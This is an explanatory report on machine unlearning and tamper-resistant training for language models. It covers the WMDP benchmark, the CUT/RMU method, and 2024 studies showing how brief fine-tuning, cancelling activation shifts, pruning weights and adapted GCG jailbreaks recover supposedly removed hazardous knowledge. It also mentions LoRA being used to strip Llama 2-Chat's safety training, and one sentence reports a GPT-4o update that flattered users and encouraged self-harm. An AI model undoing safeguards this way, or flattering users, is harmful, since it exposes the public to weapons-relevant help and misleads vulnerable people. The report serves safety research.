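# From removing hazardous knowledge to raising attackers' costs: how claims for machine unlearning and tamper-resistant training were narrowed

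## What unlearning and tamper resistance promise, and how recovery is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. It began as a privacy technique. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it also has a safety purpose, which is to produce a model that can help a biology student but has no knowledge useful to someone building a weapon. Tamper resistance, which some papers call durability, is how well a safeguard survives later deliberate changes to the model. From 2023 on, researchers proposed methods for both. Between 2024 and 2026, other researchers found that further training, often brief, restores much of the supposedly lost knowledge, and many who had spoken of removing knowledge began to speak of making it harder to recover.

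### Weights, training and access

A language model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, and removing it has proved difficult, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

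Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a small dataset. It takes much less compute than pretraining because it builds on what the model has already learned. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, and their customers use it to adapt a model to specialized data such as medical images. Each update of the weights is one step, and researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in steps.

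*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune a model with less memory. It freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices beside each large one, whose product is added to the large matrix as a correction. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,000 by 10 hold 80,000, two hundred times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three, with results on a par with ordinary fine-tuning or better. Attackers can use the method too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

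Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on the access the developer gives. A company that serves a model through its own interface keeps the weights and can screen what users send and what the model returns, close abusers' accounts, and replace the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. This makes tampering possible, but the company can still inspect the data and refuse the job.

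Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may ship filters with it, but whoever runs the model can switch them off, and nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had over 3 million downloads a month. This matters more as open-weight models improve, and the best of them trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

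### From refusing to forgetting

The usual safeguard against dangerous requests is refusal training, which is fine-tuning on examples where the model declines to help. It changes when the model answers but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact. When a company offers the model through an interface, the main threat to refusal training is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusal, and the company can fall back on filters and monitoring. Once the weights are public, those no longer protect the model, and safety training is the only mitigation still in force, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. An attacker can reverse that training with a small number of harmful examples. Even well-meaning users can weaken it, since fine-tuning on harmless data has the same effect to a lesser degree.

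Removing the knowledge is appealing because jailbreaking a model gains an attacker nothing if the model never had the dangerous facts or has lost them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this argument for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The obvious alternative was to filter hazardous documents out of the pretraining data. Li and colleagues objected that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, thought it impractical to filter the enormous datasets and run pretraining again. Unlearning offered a similar result with only a short fine-tuning run.

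Most unlearning methods use a forget set of text representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. Training pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set while keeping it close to that behaviour on the retain set. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define success as a model that should no longer "exhibit or retain" what the forget set demonstrates. These are separate requirements, because a model can stop exhibiting knowledge that its weights still hold, which is known as suppression.

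In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace much confusion to treating removal and suppression as one goal. The word "delete" is part of the problem. The owner of a database can find and erase an entry, but a model doesn't store each fact in its own place in the weights. A model's knowledge also doesn't match a list of documents, because the model learns general patterns from many texts at once.

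Developers design a safeguard against a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker has and can do. Li and colleagues wrote mainly about closed models, where the provider would unlearn the hazardous material before serving the model and the attacker would see only its outputs. An attacker who has the weights can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights, or its internal activations as it runs, to undo a safeguard. When fine-tuning recovers unlearned knowledge, researchers call it relearning.

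### Keeping score

The usual benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues published along with their case for unlearning. Its multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and it cost over $200,000 to develop. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports 3,668 in the public dataset. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The tester takes the letter the model ranks as most likely as its answer.

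The benchmark is a proxy because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and discarded questions that experts flagged as sensitive. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together. After unlearning, a low score could also mean that the model still has the knowledge but no longer shows it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which is true.

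A tester could also lower WMDP accuracy to 25% by ruining the whole model. Researchers therefore also report a broad test of general ability, most often MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, but the models in unlearning experiments are mostly small and start far lower. In Li and colleagues' own test of their method, biosecurity accuracy in the small open-weight model Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The average can still hide damage in particular subjects, and here accuracy on virology, the subject closest to the target, fell sharply. The same check applies after an attack, because an attacker gains little by restoring hazardous answers in a model that has become useless for everything else.

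A full measurement thus has three WMDP readings: before unlearning, after unlearning, and after an attack. From these comes the share of lost accuracy that the attack recovers:

recovered share = (accuracy after attack − accuracy after unlearning) ÷ (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 70% before unlearning and 30% after it, a drop of 40 points. An attacker then fine-tunes the model, and it scores 65%. The attack has recovered 35 of the 40 lost points, or 87.5%.

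If unlearning removed only a few points of accuracy, the denominator of the recovered share is small, so ordinary noise can change the result a lot. Noise matters even when the drop is larger. Deeb and Roger, who tested on 157 questions in each of two runs, put their uncertainty at up to about 5.5 points of accuracy. An error of that size in the example's last accuracy reading would change the recovered share by nearly 14 percentage points.

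Papers also use other ratios under similar names. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model stays at 70% when retrained, the recovery rate in the example is 65/70, or about 93%, compared with a recovered share of 87.5%. If the attack had failed completely and left the unlearned model at 30%, the recovery rate would still be 43%, while the recovered share would be zero. Deeb and Roger's headline result of 88% is a recovery rate, so it isn't directly comparable with recovered shares from other studies.

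### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the attack in the example had failed and the model had stayed at 30%. Its developer could claim that the hazardous knowledge is gone, that the safeguard survived the attacks tried on it, or that recovering the knowledge now takes more resources. These claims are easy to confuse in an abstract or a press release, but they need quite different evidence.

The removal claim is that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger define this exactly, using the World Health Organization's founding in 1948 as an example. If unlearning has really removed that fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those that would have resulted if the true answer had been 1949 and the training data had said so. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information,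 a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Because it compares possible training histories, no one can calculate the mutual information from a single finished model.

Researchers can look for evidence that unlearning left the knowledge in the weights. Deeb and Roger's test splits a set of independent facts in two, lets the attacker fine-tune on one part, and measures accuracy on the other. The attacker's data does not contain the answers in the second part, so if the model recovers them, they must still have been in its weights. The test works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays, took a model that had never seen any of them, and trained it on one part. Its accuracy on the rest never rose above 31.2%, not far from guessing.

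The test can refute a removal claim more firmly than it can support one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden, and the model would pass with its knowledge intact. Evidence about how a model was made gives better support. Retraining from scratch without the offending data, which the literature calls the "gold standard", guarantees that those documents had no influence on the weights. But Bogen and colleagues have good reason to keep the term in quotation marks. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from a training set and still get a model that draws something very like him, because models generalise from what remains. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty for hazardous skills, which a model may assemble from harmless pieces.

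The claim that a safeguard survived a stated set of attacks is more modest, and an experiment can establish it directly. The evidence consists of the attacks tried, the kind of data and size of budget each used, and the model's WMDP and MMLU accuracy after each one. It doesn't cover attacks that weren't tried, so its value depends heavily on who chose the attacks and how hard they tried to break the safeguard. A developer who tests only the attacks a defence was built to stop will tend to find that it works. Results are also hard to compare between papers. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit meant to standardise such tests, studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics. Two models described as robust may therefore have faced attacks of very different strength.

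The cost claim is that recovery is possible but takes more steps, data, money or skill than it would without the safeguard. Casper and colleagues think no stronger claim is possible for open weights, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so defences can only make the work "sufficiently onerous". To test a cost claim, the same attacker should use the most efficient known method against the model with the safeguard and the model without it. A third model that never learned the material is also useful, because it indicates how much effort it takes to teach the subject from scratch. Deeb and Roger note that without some such baseline, the number of steps does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that greatly multiplies the steps needed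 can still be a trivial obstacle.

The removal claim is the strongest, but it does not imply the cost claim. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define recovery time as the time taken by the fastest attack in a stated family, and argue that a model can hold no information about the target and still learn it quickly. Conversely, knowledge may stay in the weights and be slow to recover.

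Deeb and Roger grant that safety does not strictly require removing information, and that making it hard enough to reach could be enough. They still prefer removal as the target because past judgments of how hard is hard enough have been too optimistic. They asked researchers proposing a method to state which of the two goals it is meant to achieve.

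## 2023 to early 2024: the first claims that hazardous knowledge could be removed

The claim that safeguards increase the resources an attacker needs, which many researchers adopted in 2025, is older than the claim that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) aimed to increase the computing, data and talent needed to adapt a public model to a harmful task, but did not propose to make the model forget anything. Removal became the main claim in March 2024, when Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark together with an unlearning method.

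### Making the attacker start from scratch

Henderson and colleagues at Stanford assumed that the attacker already has the weights. The version of their paper presented at a conference in August 2023 cites the recent leak of Meta's Llama model, which Meta had offered only to approved applicants, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Export controls on chips, licences and content filters are all much less effective after such a leak. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Henderson and colleagues wanted a last layer of defence in the weights themselves.

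Henderson and colleagues called the problem task blocking. An adversary can adapt the model in several ways, such as fine-tuning with various settings, and picks whichever gives the best performance on the harmful task. The defender looks for weights that do about as well as ordinary ones on desired tasks but need more examples or longer training to adapt to the harmful one. The defence fully succeeds when the adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model", so the most it can take away is the head start that the pretrained model gives. It also doesn't help if someone else has published an equally capable model without the safeguard, a weakness they pointed out in access controls.

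While the defender is still training the model, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) simulates an attacker fine-tuning it on the harmful task, then adjusts the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. It also trains the model on the task it should still be able to do. In a small experiment on a BERT-style language model, an early kind much smaller than today's chatbots, MLAC largely prevented fine-tuning for gender identification and left the model able to classify people's professions. A simpler method, which penalised the unwanted ability without simulating the fine-tuning, did not make the attack significantly harder.

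The name "self-destructing" overstates what the method does, which is to make the weights a poor starting point for the blocked task. Nothing in the model breaks when an attacker begins work. The result was also modest, covering a single classification skill and ordinary fine-tuning, with more advanced attacks left to later work. But success was clearly measurable, because anyone could compare the effort of adapting the protected model with the effort of training a new one.

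### Unlearning a whole subject

Unlearning research had meanwhile concentrated on erasing particular records or facts. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich went further and tried to make a language model forget the world of Harry Potter. Li and colleagues wanted to remove an entire field of hazardous knowledge, using a limited sample of texts and without training on the test questions.

The WMDP paper sorted knowledge into three levels. The model was meant to keep the first, general biology, and lose the second, the expert-level knowledge that WMDP tests. The third was the most dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, which the researchers also wanted the model to lack. They expected most of this material to depend on the second level, so a model without that level would also lack much of the third.

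To check whether the public questions could stand in for more sensitive ones, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that they had discarded as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions are an adequate substitute, but weaker evidence about real misuse, because both sets came from the same question-writing effort and neither tests whether a model could guide someone through a long task. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

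For biosecurity, the forget set consisted of research papers, including those the question writers had used as sources. For cybersecurity, it consisted of passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, which the researchers selected by keyword and then filtered with another language model. The method never trained on the questions themselves. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

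### CUT, and why RMU replaced it

The first version of the paper calls the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, or CUT. It changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer. CUT was meant to make the activations for hazardous text match those of a model with little knowledge of the subject, and to leave the activations for all other text unchanged.

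The method first needs a direction that represents ignorance. For a keyword such as "bioterrorism", Li and colleagues fed the original model two short statements, one telling it that it was a novice at the subject and one telling it that it was an expert. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first:

h = M₀(novice statement) − M₀(expert statement)

Here M₀ is the activations of the original model, which stays frozen for reference, at one chosen layer. The difference h is a vector, and they computed one for each keyword. They then trained a copy of the model, with activations M, to reduce two errors:

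forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² over hazardous texts x

retain loss = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖² over ordinary texts x

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each loss is a squared distance. The number c sets how far to push. The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. A larger α gives more weight to preserving other abilities.

An example with only two activations shows how the losses work. Suppose a hazardous sentence produces the activations (3, 1) in the original model, h is (−1, 2) and c is 2. The target is then (1, 5). When training begins, the copy still produces (3, 1), so the forget loss for that sentence is 2² + 4² = 20, and training changes the weights to reduce it. An ordinary sentence starts with a retain loss of zero, which rises only if those changes alter the sentence's activations.

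Training changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, leaving all later layers unchanged. This saved memory and made the method practical on a model with 34 billion weights.

The choice of retain set was an early sign of trouble. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text so that the method could learn to separate harmless material from closely related hazardous material. But they got better results with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because a retain set too similar to the forget set risked teaching the model the unlearned knowledge again.

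After publication, further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the model's activations on hazardous text larger, and that the direction in which it pushed them did not matter. The researchers replaced the novice-minus-expert vectors with random vectors of the same length, got the same performance, and renamed the method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. In Yi-34B, the larger model, activations on hazardous text became far larger after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology and computing text stayed close to their original size.

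The change undercut the original explanation of the method, because a random vector does not represent a novice's understanding. More likely, hazardous text now produces activations so far outside the normal range that the unchanged later layers cannot turn them into a sensible answer. If so, the method could lower test scores without erasing the facts.

The revised version, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, also cut the benchmark from 4,157 questions to 3,668. Of these, 1,273 cover biosecurity, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. References to RMU and WMDP in later studies are usually to the revised version.

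### What the scores showed

Both versions report large drops in accuracy on the hazardous subjects and small ones on MMLU. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after unlearning.

| Model | Version and method | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | first, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | revised, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
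| Yi-34B | first, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Yi-34B | revised, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | revised, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The questions changed along with the method, so small differences between the CUT and RMU rows are weak evidence about which method is better. Even the unmodified Zephyr-7B scored differently on the two question sets.

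The original Zephyr-7B scored 40.5 points above chance in biosecurity, and CUT removed 36.2 of those points, or 89%. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on the same model. The best of them, SCRUB, removed about half of the margin and lowered the MMLU score by 4.8 points. LLMU removed 15%, lowered the MMLU score by 13.3 points and left the model almost unable to hold a conversation. CUT was an advance by these measures, which helps explain why other researchers took it up as the method to beat.

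RMU was less precise than the MMLU average suggests. In the revised version, it reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and on its computer security questions from 65% to 45%. Accuracy on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Yi-34B lost more, falling from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology and from 84% to 46% in computer security. The virology and computer security questions test introductory knowledge that Li and colleagues had meant the models to keep, and they acknowledged that the method removed too much.

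### Two tests of robustness

Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether the low scores hid knowledge that could still be brought out.

In the first, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes at every layer on half of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

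That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. A linear probe reads activations, not weights, and it detects information only if the activations encode it linearly. CUT disrupts the activations at an early layer, and later layers compute from the disrupted activations. Training never changed the later layers' weights, so any facts stored there would remain, but a probe could not detect them.

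The second test was GCG, an automated search for a jailbreak that uses the model's internal calculations to choose text to add to the prompt. Li and colleagues tried it on Yi-34B with one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps but had still failed against the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end chip. By then the unlearned model was producing gibberish.

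GCG is a demanding attack because it uses internal calculations that an ordinary customer of a hosted model cannot see. But the experiment used only two prompts, and Li and colleagues called it qualitative and its result "a signal" of resilience. The gibberish also suggests that the model was disrupted more than that it lacked the knowledge, since someone who knows no virology will usually give a wrong or vague answer in complete sentences. Neither test involved changing the weights, which is the first thing an attacker with a downloaded copy would do.

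### "Irrecoverable", but only through an interface

Li and colleagues drew strong claims from these tests. In an announcement from the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that led the project, they said that CUT "removes hazardous knowledge". In the paper, they wrote that a primary motivation for unlearning was to make knowledge "irrecoverable, even when subject to optimization pressure". They stated the result more narrowly than this goal, reporting that linear probes and adversarial attacks failed to recover the knowledge. Still, they claimed without qualification in the introduction that unlearned models lack the knowledge a malicious user would need, even after a jailbreak.

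Li and colleagues wrote in the same paper's discussion that unlearning could stop people from misusing an open-weight model as released, but that their work did not deal with relearning. In a separate discussion of the work's wider impact, they wrote that attackers could "trivially" put unlearned information back into a model with public weights.

An appendix to the WMDP paper describes a test in which CUT was applied to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. The resulting model was then fine-tuned on the cybersecurity forget set until it stopped improving, and its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. The revised paper reprints this result under the name RMU, though it comes from CUT and the original benchmark.

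This experiment is limited evidence about whether the method removed the knowledge, because the attacker trained the model on the same text that the method had tried to make it forget. The model might have learned the material afresh, and the experiment had no baseline model to rule this out. The appendix also doesn't give the number of training steps, so the result doesn't show how much training the attack required. Even so, the result was enough to warn developers who were about to publish a model's weights.

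The two positions are consistent because Li and colleagues were mainly protecting closed models. They did consider customers who fine-tune a model on harmful data through the provider's interface. In their proposal, the provider would carry out the customer's fine-tuning, then unlearn the hazardous material, and only then let the customer use the model. Because unlearning would always follow fine-tuning, it would not matter that fine-tuning can undo unlearning, so they left fine-tuning after unlearning outside the threat model.

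They also proposed that providers keep the original model and offer it to vetted users, such as security professionals and virologists, so that defenders would not lose useful knowledge. This depends on providers reliably checking who their customers are. Under the plan for custom models, the provider would also have to run unlearning again after every fine-tuning job, and unlearning would have to work as well on a model just fine-tuned on hazardous data as on the original.

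Under this threat model, the removal claim was stronger than the provider needed. If users can only send text, suppression that no prompt can overcome protects the public as well as removal would. The difference matters once an attacker can change the weights, and Li and colleagues reported failure in that case. Their evidence supported a useful but narrower claim, that unlearned models had withstood a few attacks that did not change the weights.

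Li and colleagues stated this limit from the start, which matters for judging whether the later shift to cost claims was a retreat or a clarification. But the limit was easy to miss beside a headline about removing knowledge, and the wording made it easy to apply the claim to any model that had gone through the procedure. They also published their code and models, so other researchers could try the fine-tuning that the threat model had excluded.

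## 2024: knowledge returns after fine-tuning on little or unrelated data

In 2024, several research groups fine-tuned unlearned models to test whether the knowledge was gone. They usually chose training data that did not contain the test answers. The models recovered the answers anyway, so the weights must still have held them. Most of these models were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

### Remembering or learning again

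An attacker who fine-tunes an unlearned model on hazardous text may bring back knowledge that the weights still hold, or may teach the model the subject again. Accuracy rises in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester can train the model on text that does not contain the answers. Suppose two models fail a virology test, one because it suppresses what it knows and the other because it never learned any virology. Both may pass after training on a virology textbook, but only the first can pass after training on text with no virology in it. Recovery after training on text without the answers therefore refutes a claim that the knowledge was removed, while recovery after training on the forget set does not.

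The fine-tuning experiment in the appendix of the WMDP paper had this weakness, and so did an earlier test of the Harry Potter model that Eldan and Russinovich made from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model. They measured forgetting with a "Familiarity" score, for which the model continued passages connected with the books and GPT-4 graded how much knowledge of the series the continuations showed. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

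In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the unlearned model and the original on excerpts from the first three Harry Potter books, using 800 sentences in one experiment and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the whole series. After 8,000 sentences, the unlearned model came close to the original model's score, though it still trailed an original model that had received the same training. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the excerpts contained answers to some of the test questions. The unlearned model could therefore have learned those answers during fine-tuning, whatever it knew before.

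Lynch and colleagues had better evidence from tests without retraining. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the series. The unlearned model beat the original on short answers and came much closer to it on two-option questions than the Familiarity scores would suggest. Those scores were probably low because Eldan and Russinovich had trained the model to replace the books' distinctive names with generic ones, and Familiarity rewards the distinctive names. Linear probes could also read the answers to easy questions from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's. Only one of the 17 earlier papers that Lynch and colleagues surveyed had tested whether fine-tuning brings knowledge back.

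### Training on text without the answers

In June 2024, Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published experiments in which they retrained unlearned models on related text that left out the answers. In one, they fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Harry Potter text, made it unlearn that text, and then retrained it on parts of the text after deleting every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The retrained model could again name Hermione Granger when a question described her.

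They did the same with TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and the small model Phi-1.5. The model unlearned 200 questions and answers about ten authors. Retraining it on data that left out one book by each author brought back the missing titles. In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against models that had undergone only a little unlearning, and less often as the amount of unlearning grew. Longer retraining did not always help the attacker. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

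To test hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, including gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the forget set less likely. They then retrained the models on general background about the topics of 15 WMDP questions, taken from public articles and filtered to remove the answers. They asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10. In one case, gradient ascent lowered the average score to 1.27, and retraining raised it to 6.2, close to the level before unlearning. When they used LoRA for the unlearning on Zephyr-7B, the original model scored 5.92, the unlearned versions between 1 and 1.67, and the retrained versions between 5.08 and 5.2.

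These scores are weaker evidence than multiple-choice accuracy because the scoring model rated how well a reply responded to the question, and a fluent but wrong reply can score well. The filtering also relied on a language model to identify the answers. But the Harry Potter and TOFU experiments, where success meant producing one exact name or title, support the same conclusion.

Hu and colleagues explained the effect with a simpler experiment. They trained a Llama 2 model to memorise lists of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", the model began writing "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining data. After 17 steps of retraining, it did so every time if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists,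 97% of the time for five occurrences, 23% for three, and never for one.

Most unlearning methods lower the probability of each word in the forget set without breaking the links between words, so restoring one word can also restore the words the model associates with it. In this experiment, retraining on lists of women's names that never included the pair brought it back 20% of the time, compared with 9% for retraining on gibberish.

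### Ten passages of general biology

In September 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined RMU, the method that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They proposed that any claim to have removed knowledge fails if an attacker can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that shares little or no information with the target knowledge.

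The experiments used three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. The second was trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats hazardous answers as bad examples and makes them less likely. The third had received only refusal training on the same hazardous subjects. The comparison with refusal training matters because the case for unlearning rested on its being harder to undo.

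They fine-tuned each version on 5 to 1,000 examples from the forget set, a collection of general biology papers, or Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had gathered the biology papers as a retain set, leaving out papers and topics behind the test questions. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, where the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
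| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 general biology examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling a shift in the activations, with no training | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Fine-tuning on ten examples of general biology recovered 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. By this measure, RMU was slightly easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was harder to undo, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by six points. The attack lowered MMLU accuracy by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered completely.

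Łucki and colleagues call the biology papers "unrelated" to the hazardous questions, which overstates the difference. Li and colleagues had stopped using this kind of text as a retain set partly because it risked teaching the model the unlearned material again. But relearning is unlikely to explain the recovery here, because the fine-tuning set was so small. After the attack on RMU, the model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, and ten passages of general biology cannot contain 400 specialised answers. The same reasoning applies slightly less strongly to the five forget-set examples, which may have contained a few answers but far too few to explain the rise.

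In November 2024, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* similarly reported that retraining on benign data restored harmful abilities in models unlearned with RMU or the older method LLMU.

### Where the knowledge sits

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a defender can argue that the attack added knowledge to the model. That argument does not apply to several of Łucki and colleagues' other attacks.

They compared the activations of the unlearned and original models on hazardous text and found that unlearning had shifted them in consistent directions. When they cancelled the shift while the RMU model was running, it scored 64.7%, about the same as the original model. The attack changed no weights, so the model could not have learned anything from it. Cancelling the shift at only the three layers that RMU had trained was enough to recover the full score.

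The design of RMU had already raised the suspicion that the method disturbs activations early in the network and leaves the facts untouched in the rest of it, and the result supports that suspicion. Once the disturbance is gone, the later layers can use those facts as before. Arditi and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and RMU turned out to have a similar weak point.

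Łucki and colleagues needed the original model for comparison to reach 64.7%, and an attacker who downloads only the unlearned version may not have it. Without it, they reached between 52.5% and 54.6%, still recovering 66% to 72% of the lost accuracy. The original model is unlikely to have leaked answers through the comparison, because the attack takes from it only an average shift at each layer, far too little to encode answers to hundreds of questions.

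In another attack, Łucki and colleagues removed the 0.9% of the RMU model's weights that seemed most responsible for the drop in hazardous knowledge, and accuracy rose to 54.0%. Removing weights is unlikely to teach a model virology, so the knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning.

Łucki and colleagues also re-examined the two robustness tests in the WMDP paper. Li and colleagues had taken the failure of linear probes as a sign that RMU did more than hide information. Łucki and colleagues used a related technique to read answers from each layer of the RMU model and again found accuracy close to guessing. But the same model later scored 64.7%, so the failure of the probes was weak evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger made the same point, noting that probes fail on RMU models from which a jailbreak can still extract the knowledge.

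The other test was GCG, the automated jailbreak search that had failed against Yi-34B. Łucki and colleagues think the standard version works poorly against the noise that methods like RMU add to the activations, so its failure can make a defence look stronger than it is. They adapted the search to unlearned models and ran it on six questions. It produced a single piece of text that, when added to other questions, raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%. This result also matters for closed models, the setting Li and colleagues cared about most, because the search needed access to the model's internals but the finished text is only a prompt.

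A model that regains its test score is not always a usable assistant. With the jailbreak text in place, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy by retraining it, but could not get it to complete sentences from the unlearned material. Both findings make the attacks less alarming as evidence of misuse risk. They do not support the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge, because a model without the knowledge should not do well on the multiple-choice questions.

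### Facts that say nothing about one another

General biology and virology overlap, so even carefully chosen training text leaves some doubt about what the model could have worked out from it. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this doubt because the facts in the attacker's training data are independent of the facts in the test. They could also run a larger attack than Łucki and colleagues could, because adding training data did not leak more answers.

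The study used four sets of questions and tested mainly on Llama 3 8B. The first asked for the years of 20th-century events. The second used MMLU subjects, sorted into groups with little in common. The third came from WMDP, where many questions test the same information or skill. Strict filtering to remove this overlap left only 785 of the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. The fourth asked for made-up birthdays, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

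Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training the model on wrong answers. They ran the unlearning on plain sentences and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not pass just by avoiding one format.

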